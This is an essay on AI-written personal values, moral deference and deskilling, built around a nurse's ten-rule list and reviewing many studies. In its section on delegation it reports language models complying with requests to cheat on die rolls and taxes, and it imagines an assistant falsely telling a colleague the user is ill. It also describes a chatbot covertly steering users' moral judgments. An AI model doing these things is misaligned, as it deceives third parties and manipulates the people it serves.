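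The paper offers theory and no new evidence. It also predicts that managers who must justify their decisions to others could instead use AI to sharpen their judgment, because an AI often can't explain its answer well and they would have to supply the missing reasons themselves. HR Dive (2026), a trade news site, wrote that the researchers "found" this, but it is a prediction too. Experiments on automation bias give it some support, since students in the flight simulator made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy. But those students had an automated aid, so the result doesn't show that they would judge better without one. Nobody has yet followed managers to see whether either prediction comes true.

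### No direct test of moral judgment

No published experiment seems to have tested the fifth premise directly by having people rely on an AI for moral or personal decisions for some months and then face new ones alone. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. The only new data it mentions on the subject come from a classroom study that was not fully randomised and found a modest effect.

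The closest experiment tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot for about five minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down without saying so. As the title states, the changes lasted. But a person who now judges a lie more harshly may be just as good as before at noticing lies and at seeing when one would be kind. The change in her values supports the third premise more than the fifth.

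A direct test would be hard to score because moral decisions have no answer key, but researchers could still measure some parts of judgment. They might play recordings of phone calls for the nurse and check whether she can tell which callers are in distress, or describe a case and count how many of the people affected she mentions. They could also compare her quick decisions with those she makes after a week's thought. They would need to run these tests before she adopts the list and again after she gives it up, and compare her results with those of similar nurses who never had one.

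### How far other skills are a guide

Without a direct test, the argument that moral judgment weakens with disuse relies on a comparison with other skills. Whether that comparison holds depends on how often people still use moral judgment unaided, whether they find out when they are wrong, and whether they get practice elsewhere in life.

| Skill | Use without the aid | Feedback | Practice elsewhere |
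|---|---|---|---|
| Routine accounting tasks | None for years | Usually clear, since accounts must add up | Hardly any |
| Spotting adenomas | Continues on days without AI | Poor for the ones a doctor misses | None |
| Hearing distress in a voice | Every shift | Usually quick | With family, friends and patients |
| Deciding how much of her time to give | Only where no rule applies | Slow, and often missing | Some, with family and friends |

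The nurse is unlikely to lose her ability to recognise distress. Even if she ignores every evening call for a year, at work she will still be with frightened people and soon find out whether she has understood them. Few AI users have jobs like hers, though. Someone who works alone at home and lets an assistant interpret her friends' messages would get far less practice.

Her ability to decide how much of her time to give is more likely to weaken. She used to make that decision several times a week, but on most evenings she now follows her rule instead. If other rules on her list also cover extra shifts, requests from relatives and favours for friends, she will seldom have to make it at all. However, she said yes to her manager for ten years, so she may not have been good at it before. Practice without feedback doesn't reliably produce skill, so she may lose less than someone who had weighed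 such requests well.

Her list probably does less harm than regularly consulting an assistant would. An assistant can take over any decision she brings to it, including new ones, whereas ten written rules don't apply to most of her life. The evidence from fractions and fake news also comes from people who got a new answer each time, so it applies better to someone who asks an assistant every night whether to pick up the phone.

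### Whether the loss would matter

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that losing mental arithmetic to calculators may be harmless because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and most mistakes have minor consequences. They argue that language models could cause a broader loss by weakening both judgment and critical reasoning in areas where the models are not yet reliably right.

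By this standard, the nurse could lose some of her skills without much harm. If she forgets how to haggle with her manager over the rota because she relies on the rule, she has lost a narrow skill, and the rule is nearly always right about those decisions. Losing the ability to weigh a colleague's need would be more serious, because she uses the same ability with everyone she knows and the rule is a poor substitute for it.

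Vallor would object even if the rule were a perfect substitute for judgment. People regret the decline of handicrafts, even though factories make good furniture, because they think it is good for humans to be able to make beautiful and useful things. Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in the same way, but much more so. On this view, a nurse who always did the right thing by following a list, with no idea why it was right, would lack something worth having. Her colleagues might agree, since people usually want a friend to see that they are in trouble, not merely follow a rule to answer.

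### Practice with an AI

An assistant could also give people more practice than they would otherwise get. In the second fractions experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for hints later solved 76% of the problems on their own, about the same as participants who never had AI (77%). Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved the most, 89%, which suggests that the groups differed in more than how they used it.

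The fake news study offers equally tentative evidence for the same conclusion. Participants whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to spot more fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but tended to do slightly worse while talking to it. The researchers examined about twenty conversational strategies, so one or two correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of moral exercises for people who supervise AI. The responses suggest that the exercises led participants to connect moral questions with their own experience and feelings, but they do not show that participants judged better later. Vallor doubts that simulations can carry enough moral weight to build real virtue. The nurse could ask an assistant to invent ten difficult evening calls and decide what she would do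 about each before reading its opinion. That would exercise her judgment more than reading ten rules does, but her mistakes would not hurt a real colleague, and no colleague would tell her about them the next morning.

### Saving attention for harder cases

Rules might improve judgment by sparing people the easy decisions. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) accepts that handing over some tasks can free a decision-maker's judgment for other tasks. But it warns that people may always hand over the same kind of task first and so lose one narrow skill. According to the paper, there is no sure way to prevent this, since people have the most reason to use the systems that free up a lot of their judgment. It recommends that people keep asking themselves which of their abilities are declining.

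None of the removal studies tested whether people give the attention they save to harder cases. If the nurse stops arguing with her manager about the rota, she might have more patience for a colleague in trouble. She might also use the attention she saves to watch television, which would not exercise her judgment.

She would face more of the harder cases under the narrower rule, "no rota work after six", because it leaves her to decide about every other call. Vallor similarly recommends that armies automate only where human judgment is consistently and seriously bad, and keep plenty of occasions for practising it everywhere else.

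## Moral deference and moral outsourcing

The nurse could keep all her skills and still not use them, because she trusts the assistant's view of what she owes people more than her own. According to the sixth premise, this trust also shifts responsibility for her actions away from her.

Deferring, delegating and shifting blame are different acts, but that premise treats them as one. She defers if she believes she shouldn't take evening calls because the assistant wrote that she shouldn't. She delegates if she connects the assistant to her phone and lets it text her colleague that she is unavailable, so that a machine performs an act with moral weight. She shifts blame if she tells her colleague the next morning that her rules didn't allow her to answer. Deferring and delegating are both moral outsourcing, because she hands over either a judgment or an act, but she could do either and still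 take full responsibility for the result.

### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Much of the debate about moral deference starts from an example the philosopher Alison Hills gave in 2009. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong.

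Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the right conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons differ a little. Eleanor can't do this, so if someone offers her an egg or a leather belt, she has to ring her friend again.

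The nurse is in the same position if she accepted the six o'clock rule only because the assistant wrote it. She may be right to refuse most evening calls. But she can't work out what to do about a request at twenty to six or on a Saturday, because that depends on what the rule is for.

Hills argues that moral understanding matters even when a person gets every case right, because people deserve credit for a good act when they do it for the reasons that make it good, and because they should be able to justify what they do to others. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses other possible objections to trusting someone's word on moral matters, including that it damages a person's character.

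One reply is that none of this counts against deferring, because a friend's word doesn't take away any of Eleanor's understanding, even if it adds none. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post responding to Hills, argues that there is no reason to think she would understand more if she ignored a reliable friend. She could believe her friend today and work out the reasons tomorrow. Howell (2014) takes a middle position in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*. When finding out for oneself would be too burdensome, it may almost always be right to defer, but it would still have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring.

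According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, testimony can produce understanding when the speaker cooperates with the listener and doesn't just ask for trust. The nurse could have questioned the assistant about each rule until she saw the point of it or rejected it. But someone who asks for ten rules to live by may well want to stop thinking about how to live.

### Why moral deference seems odd

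People defer about most things without embarrassment. A nurse relies on the hospital pharmacist for drug interactions and on her phone for the weather. But it would sound strange if she said that assisted dying was wrong and gave as her only reason that the pharmacist thinks so.

In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), the philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why pure moral deference seems odder than deference on other subjects. Deference is "pure" when a person takes only the moral verdict from someone else, and not some fact that she was missing. Its oddness is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion. If such facts exist and aren't obvious, some people presumably know them better than others. Deferring to those people should then be no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

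*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness of moral deference by saying that people regard each other as about equally good at moral questions, and that it is odd to defer to an equal about anything. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, discusses another difficulty that McGrath raised, how to identify a moral expert. A person can check a forecast against the next day's weather without knowing any meteorology, but to check a moral adviser she has to judge whether the advice was good, which takes the same ability she was relying on the adviser for.

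If the oddness comes only from treating an equal as an authority, the nurse may defer to an adviser who is better than she is. But if nobody can tell which advisers are better, it doesn't help her much that a good one exists.

### The case for trusting a better judge

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that examples like Eleanor's make an everyday practice look unusual. In its examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, a girl can't decide whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her, and a woman often can't tell whether her emails are rude. Each asks a friend and believes the answer, and hardly anyone would think badly of them for it.

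Sliwa gives two good reasons for such trust. The first is bias: Susan is likely to make excuses for her friends, and she can know this without knowing how far to correct for it. The second is that seeing unfairness or rudeness is a skill, like reading an X-ray, and some people have had more practice. When deference does seem disturbing, Sliwa blames the person's ignorance, not the deference itself, as when a man rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child.

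In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that deferring to someone else's moral judgment can reduce the risk of doing wrong. He describes supporting military campaigns that he later concluded were unjustified, which a friend had seen much sooner. When they disagree about the next campaign, this record gives him reason to believe the friend. If he stuck to his own judgment, he would be accepting a higher chance of supporting something terrible so that the opinion could be his own, and other people would bear most of that risk.

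The argument for moral deference suits someone whose judgment is known to be bad. Suppose a man sends furious messages after quarrels, always sure that the other person deserves them and always ashamed within a week. If his sister has usually been right about which messages he should delete, it would be vain of him to insist on deciding for himself. An adviser only needs to judge better than he does, and an AI assistant might well do that when he is angry. However, his sister may have heard the other side of the quarrel, while the assistant has only what he types. People with poor judgment may also choose their advisers badly, or keep asking until one agrees with them.

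The nurse has a similar record with her manager. She has given in to him for years and regretted it, so she has good reason to take advice about refusing him. But she has no record of misjudging colleagues in distress, so Enoch's argument gives her no reason to defer to advice about them.

### Trusting a rule for years

Enoch's friend considers each campaign as it comes. Suppose Enoch had instead written down one general sentence from the friend years ago and applied it ever since without asking the friend again. He would still have the friend's conclusion, but without the judgment that made it worth trusting.

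The nurse did something similar when she adopted her list. She deferred to the assistant once, and since then she has had to judge each call herself. Anna can learn from her friend's comments on one email after another, but nobody corrects how the nurse applies her rule.

Her reasons for trusting the rule can also become outdated. The ward may get a more considerate manager, or a colleague who used to have a husband at home may now live alone. A friend would hear about such changes and might give different advice, but the written rule stays the same.

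Most of Sliwa's examples concern whether a standard that a person already accepts, such as not being rude, applies to a particular case, whereas the nurse took on new standards. Sliwa doubts that there is a sharp line between the two, and argues that where taking on a new standard seems wrong, the trust itself is not the problem. Even if so, a mistaken rule does damage every time the nurse applies it, while the damage is limited to one email if Anna's friend misjudges it.

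### Whether an assistant is a reliable moral source

The best evidence that an assistant can give good moral advice comes from people's opinions of it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. In 2023 they had GPT-4 answer the same dilemmas in Appiah's style. The judges, 17 academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 other people, rated the two sources about equally useful without knowing which answers came from the AI. When the judges had to choose between two answers, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

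Useful advice isn't always right, and the judges could assess whether it was right only by their own moral views, which is the difficulty McGrath raised. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". That average is probably a better guide than the angry man's opinion at midnight. It is less helpful in a particular case, such as deciding whether the nurse owes her colleague an hour of her evening, and it may include any mistake that most people make.

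A reliable adviser should also give the same answer to the same question. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a later comparison in which small changes of wording affected language models' moral choices far more than people's. Newer models may do better, but the nurse made only one request, so she can't know whether another phrasing would have produced a different list.

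An adviser should sometimes decline to judge. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated questions about who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, based on cases that had divided readers online. No model refused to answer. Three usually offered thoughts without a verdict, as a sensible friend often would, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time.

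In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) raise the more basic objection that language models produce likely text without any concern for truth. This objection isn't enough on its own, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either. People can trust a thermometer because they can check it against other thermometers, but they have no comparable check on moral advice. Landes and colleagues add that a person who weighs the reasons in the advice doesn't need to trust its source, because an unreliable source can still make a good point.

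So an assistant may judge common questions better than some people do, when they can give it all the relevant facts. That doesn't make it an authority on what a particular person should value. If the nurse relies on it for that, she has to weigh its reasons herself.

### Following advice without noticing

Krügel and colleagues then tested whether ChatGPT's contradictory answers affected people's judgments. Each participant read one of the answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, a person can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, a person can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

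The advice moved people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which answer the majority gave. It had about the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers if people had set it aside.

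The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly name their adviser and its recommendation. People who remember advice are probably more likely to have used it, so the effect across everyone may be smaller. The study also used runaway trolley dilemmas, about which few people have firm views. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's but didn't sway every decision, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence.

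### Advice that seems good enough

Landes and colleagues tested advice from GPT-4o on more familiar dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants in the UK marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first study, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Again, it didn't matter whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

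In the second study, 490 people first tried out an "AdviceAI" that gave either sensible advice or nonsense. For example, when one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the nonsense version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. People who had seen the nonsense trusted the AI much less than those who had seen sensible advice, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced both groups about equally.

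The third study, with 663 people, compared justifications for keeping the laptop for the online buyer. Some participants read good reasons, and some read only a recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. Both kinds of advice made answers about 8 points more selfish on average, with no significant difference between them. Others read absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price. Their answers became about 7 points more generous. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, so it needs confirming.

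Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough and reject it only if something looks obviously wrong. The evidence for deference is weaker than this suggests, because the neutral summary mentioned the main reason for the selfish choice, that the laptop would fetch $300 instead of $200. Some participants may have responded to that reminder rather than the recommendation. But *Justification optional* (2026), a separate experiment with 1,269 people, also found that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. Krügel and colleagues, who ran it, explain that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

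If people check advice this way, the nurse would probably have noticed an absurd rule on her list. "No work requests after six" is sensible advice for many tired people, so it passes the check whether or not it suits her. Giving a good reason for each rule might not have made her examine it more closely.

### Distrust that gives little protection

Many people say they don't want moral advice from an AI. In the second part of the Wharton study, Meincke and colleagues showed 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist. Those who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Others read a human's answer and an AI's, with the sources named, and chose the human's 53.2% of the time. When the researchers hid the sources, the share choosing the human's answer fell to 46.3%.

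The fall from 72.6% may overstate how much reading the advice changed people's minds, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. The smaller difference between the named and hidden sources doesn't have this problem, and it shows that some people still marked advice down for coming from an AI. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

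Other research suggests that distrusting AI does little to stop people from following its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but still tended to move their own judgments toward the AI's advice. Rotterdam School of Management describes research in which telling people that unethical advice came from an AI didn't change what they did. The nurse may therefore follow her list even if she sincerely says that she would never let a machine decide what is right.

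### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do when a machine acts for them rather than only advising them. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to do it.

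| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among those who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how clearly people had to admit to themselves that they were cheating. To cheat with exact rules, a participant had to write an instruction such as "if the die shows 1, report 6," while someone using the dial could ask for profit and let the program misreport the roll.

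The 15% figure may exaggerate the contrast. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. A quarter of the people who wrote exact rules also cheated, which the researchers hadn't expected.

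In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the result for exact rules. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. By contrast, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by obeying.

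In the fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Machines were again much more likely than human agents to cheat in full. Participants gave instructions only in ordinary language, so the comparison between vague goals and exact rules comes from the die-roll tasks alone.

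### What a vague goal allows

These results support the nurse's six o'clock rule over a gentler-sounding goal such as "protect my energy." The rule is crude, but it is explicit about whom she will turn away. With the vaguer goal, she can ignore a colleague's call without ever having written, or perhaps thought, that she ignores people who need her.

The risk is greatest when the assistant acts for her. If she tells it to protect her energy and lets it reply to her messages, it might falsely tell her colleague that she is ill. She would not have asked it to lie, just as the people who turned the dial never typed a false number. A human assistant might have refused to send that message, or at least asked her first.

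The experiment is less comparable to her situation when she applies the goal herself. She has to let the phone ring, so she may feel the moral discomfort that participants avoided by using the program. Nobody seems to have tested whether vague personal goals make people behave worse when no machine carries them out. She can easily test her own goal by writing down what it requires when a colleague calls in tears. If she is ashamed to write "let it ring", she had overlooked something because the goal was vague.

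The nurse may also not want to look for mistakes in a rule. Slides by Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) summarise research in which people took advantage of a bot's faulty decisions instead of correcting them. A rule that wrongly excuses her from a tiring conversation is convenient, so she has a motive not to notice the mistake.

### Shifting the blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura used "moral disengagement" for the ways people violate their own standards without condemning themselves. One way is displacement of responsibility, in which a person sees her act as the result of an authority's orders rather than her own choice. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, for example, the experimenter assured worried participants that he was responsible for whatever happened to the person they believed they were shocking.

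Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can trigger this mechanism and several others, but they offer no new data. They draw on interviews by Nichol and colleagues (2023), in which many developers of medical AI distanced themselves from responsibility for the harm it might do. These developers were building AI rather than taking moral advice from it.

Experiments on blame provide more direct evidence. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let people choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to someone else. When that other person chose unfairly, those who lost out mostly punished the delegate rather than the person who had delegated. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung studied text conversations in which an AI suggested replies. When a conversation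 went badly, people shifted some of the blame from their human partner to the AI.

There is less evidence about how people judge themselves. In the flight simulator, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, but that is only a correlation. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral feelings after delegating and found no clear pattern. They suggest that delegating makes cheating feel less bad, which fits what people did, but they didn't observe that feeling.

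The nurse's list may also work through what Bandura called moral justification, in which a person comes to see a harmful act as admirable. An order from a manager lets her think the choice wasn't hers, while a list titled "My values" encourages her to see the choice as her own and be proud of it. She could then tell her colleague, "I was protecting my boundaries," without feeling she had anything to explain.

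### Whether "my framework told me to" is an excuse

A justification shows that an act was right, while an excuse accepts that it was wrong but denies that the person deserves the blame. The nurse's rule might help to justify leaving the phone to ring if she had told everyone on the ward that she doesn't answer after six and had arranged for someone else to take urgent calls. Not answering could then be quite reasonable, but because of the arrangement rather than because the rule was on her list.

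The rule is a poor excuse. People usually excuse someone who was forced to act or who didn't know what she was doing. Nothing forced the nurse to let the phone ring. A soldier who disobeys an order may face prison, but the nurse would face at most some disappointment in herself for breaking her rule.

She can more truthfully say that she didn't know her colleague was in crisis. Whether this excuses her depends on why she didn't know. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich, 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who leaves her training early to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the lesson on reviving infants, and later a baby dies because she uses the wrong procedure. Anne did her best at the poolside, but many people would still blame her for leaving the training.

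The nurse likewise adopted ten rules after a quick read, and one of them kept her from finding out what her colleague wanted. Her case is milder than Anne's, because Anne knew she was taking a risk. The nurse may not have known that a sensible-looking list could mislead her, so she is less to blame for the first unanswered call. If she learns the next day what happened and keeps the rule unchanged, she no longer has this excuse.

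She also can't pass the blame to the assistant. In *Blame it on the AI?* (2022), Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that an AI moral adviser doesn't meet the conditions for moral responsibility, so people can't use one to escape their own responsibility. The company behind the assistant may be at fault if it presented guesses about her as her values, but its blame doesn't have to reduce hers. She would still owe her colleague an apology, just as she would if a friend had given her the same bad advice.

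The sixth premise is therefore partly right about psychology, since people may feel less responsible for acts they have outsourced, and others may blame them less. But it is wrong about ethics, because the person who adopts a rule remains answerable for what she does under it. Deference also makes it harder to answer for those acts. The nurse owes her colleague a reason when asked why she didn't pick up, but she may not have one if she took the rule on trust.

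## What an assistant should do when asked to define a user's values

The nurse asked for ten rules and got them in under a minute, so she had little reason to examine any of them. The assistant could instead have asked her questions and written nothing, drafted rules only from evenings she described, or told her what it thought of her rules.

### Writing what the user asks for

The nurse is an adult, and she asked for a list. An assistant that withholds it because she might take it too seriously is being paternalistic. She could buy a book of rules without anyone checking whether she had reflected enough. She may also want something to disagree with. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which users found an AI system's guesses about them a useful prompt for self-reflection, whether or not the guesses were right.

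However, people may not feel that goals written for them are theirs. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, 2026) reports an experiment in which 470 people either wrote their own goals or received goals that a language model wrote from their personal reflections. The model's goals scored far higher on a standard checklist for good goals, with criteria such as being specific and measurable. But people felt much less ownership of them (Cohen's *d* = 1.38, where 0.8 counts as large) and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the others.

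Feelings of ownership statistically accounted for the difference, but Chi didn't assign those feelings at random, so something related to them could be the cause. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities, who Chi thinks are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

This result makes AI-written values seem less risky in one respect, since people who don't act on a list can't be misled by it. But Chi studied goals, which take effort to pursue. The nurse can follow "no work requests after six" just by not answering the phone, so she may keep the rule even if she feels no attachment to it.

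An AI's involvement doesn't always weaken motivation. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) found that an AI career coach helped people make progress on their goals, and attributes this to people feeling accountable to someone.

### Asking questions and nothing else

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2020) proposes an assistant that leaves moral conclusions to the user. It would ask for the user's reasons, check their facts and logic, press them on what their words mean and point out their likely biases. It might ask the nurse what counts as a work request, or whether she would want her sister to treat her calls the same way. Answering would give her practice in the judgment she needs in June, and if her colleague asked why she hadn't picked up, she could give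 her own reasons.

Questions aren't neutral, though. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) doubts that even Socrates could have been completely open about values, since something must determine which questions he asked. "What do you need in the evenings?" and "Who relies on you in the evenings?" would lead the nurse to different lists.

A chatbot can also steer people while seeming not to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot posing as neutral worked through questions with 53 people. Their moral judgments moved in the direction the researchers had chosen, and the shift was larger two weeks later. People didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated it no more convincing than a control chatbot that left their views unchanged. Developers presumably don't instruct ordinary assistants to steer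 people, as the researchers did here, but asking questions clearly doesn't prevent influence.

Questions alone may also be less helpful. In a lab study with 80 people, *Thinking Assistants* (2023) found that assistants combining reflective questions with expert knowledge guided people through important decisions better than those that only asked questions, only gave advice or did neither.

Some people need to stop deliberating. *The synthetic position*, a theoretical paper about young adults, describes a student choosing between a secure job at home and a riskier one in another city. She has a chatbot argue both sides and then speak as her future self on each path. By the early hours she can explain her situation very well but still hasn't decided. Cheng and colleagues likewise warn that a model that will analyse a problem indefinitely may encourage rumination.

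The charge of paternalism also applies to an assistant that only asks questions. If the nurse asks for a list of values and the assistant only questions her, it has decided that she isn't ready for the list.

### Drafting from the user's own evidence

An assistant could write the rules but base each one on something specific the nurse had done or said, and show her what that was. The interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues worked roughly this way, asking about meaningful choices before writing anything. The nurse can check "you redid the rota on three evenings in February and told me each time that you wished you had refused" more easily than "you value your evenings."

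This policy seems the best starting point for her request because it gives her a draft and shows her what the draft is based on. Its weakness is that past behaviour isn't a reliable guide to what someone values. The nurse said yes to her ward manager for ten years, so a model trained on her behaviour could list being available as one of her values. That would describe her habits accurately, but it wouldn't help someone who was trying to change them.

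A user's own account of her values has gaps. Lang favours combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, because people can lack insight into themselves and the records need interpreting.

### Which self the assistant should serve

Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to become. It recommends whatever it expects to bring her closer to the second. For example, if a traveller asks whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has cooked, the answer depends on whether she hopes to be a strict vegetarian or only to think more carefully about what she eats.

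Suppose the adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian and she replies that this isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her, or she may have changed. Or she may still hold the ideal and be disowning it because dinner smells good, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Lang calls the adviser's difficulty the Anchoring Problem. If the adviser "drops anchor" and keeps to the values it recorded, it will resist real changes of mind, but if it "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever she now says she values, it will go along with every excuse.

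The nurse's assistant could face the same puzzle if she tells it in June that the six o'clock rule "isn't really me". The list may always have been wrong, her colleague's crisis may have taught her something, or her manager may have worn her down again.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which user and adviser owe each other explanations. If the user says she *never* cared about something, the adviser's record is probably wrong, but if she says she *no longer* cares, she has probably changed. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while feeling distant from the old value suggests a real change. The adviser asks for more explanation when a change is large, sudden and hard to account for. It waits for good reasons before updating its picture of her, but it doesn't veto her decisions.

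These signs are plausible, but they could mislead an assistant in the nurse's case. She might be so used to a rule that breaking it feels like betraying herself, even if it was never right for her. An assistant also becomes very hard to correct if it treats her objection as weakness of will. *AI for life strategy advice* describes an extreme version of this problem, in which one AI setup read a short description of the writer's goals and declared them a defence against grief. Claude observed in a later discussion with the writer that such a diagnosis "can't be wrong", because any objection counts as further evidence of defensiveness.

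Sometimes breaking a principle is also better than following it. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. If the nurse breaks the rule on her list and picks up the phone, her assistant should at least consider that the rule may be wrong.

Lang would by default support values a person has endorsed after deliberation. That seems reasonable, but the nurse's list doesn't qualify, because she liked it after one quick read. An assistant should therefore hold her to it much less firmly than to a commitment she had argued through. If the assistant can't tell whether she has changed or is giving in, it can record that she disagreed with the rule and why. This is close to Lang's advice to wait when the evidence is unclear.

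### Offering frank moral views

If the nurse's draft includes "other people's emergencies aren't mine", a frank assistant would tell her that this seems too harsh on colleagues who have stood by her. One argument for frankness is that the assistant will influence her anyway. Lang notes that there is rarely an unbiased way to convey an idea, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of influence leave people able to decide for themselves. The nurse can recognise and reject a stated opinion more easily than one hidden in the assistant's choice of ten rules.

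Another argument is that the nurse's colleagues have to live with her rules too. An assistant that helps her pursue any value she likes sides with her against them. Lang considers someone who sincerely wants to eradicate disability through forced sterilisation, and suggests that developers could exclude values far outside accepted moral debate. Lang relies mostly on co-reasoning to expose ordinary bad values to scrutiny. But Lang's adviser would tell the nurse only what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, never what is right. That won't help her colleagues if she wishes to be someone who doesn't care about them.

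Sharma and colleagues make the main opposing argument. They think each person must discover her own values, so an AI that substitutes its value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good. An assistant's opinion also reaches far more people than a friend's, and people tend to defer to AI moral advice even when they say they distrust it.

How much an opinion influences people may depend on what is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. People may therefore enjoy advice, or even change their stated judgments,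 without changing what they do with their own money. But an opinion that shapes a rule could affect hundreds of choices rather than a single donation.

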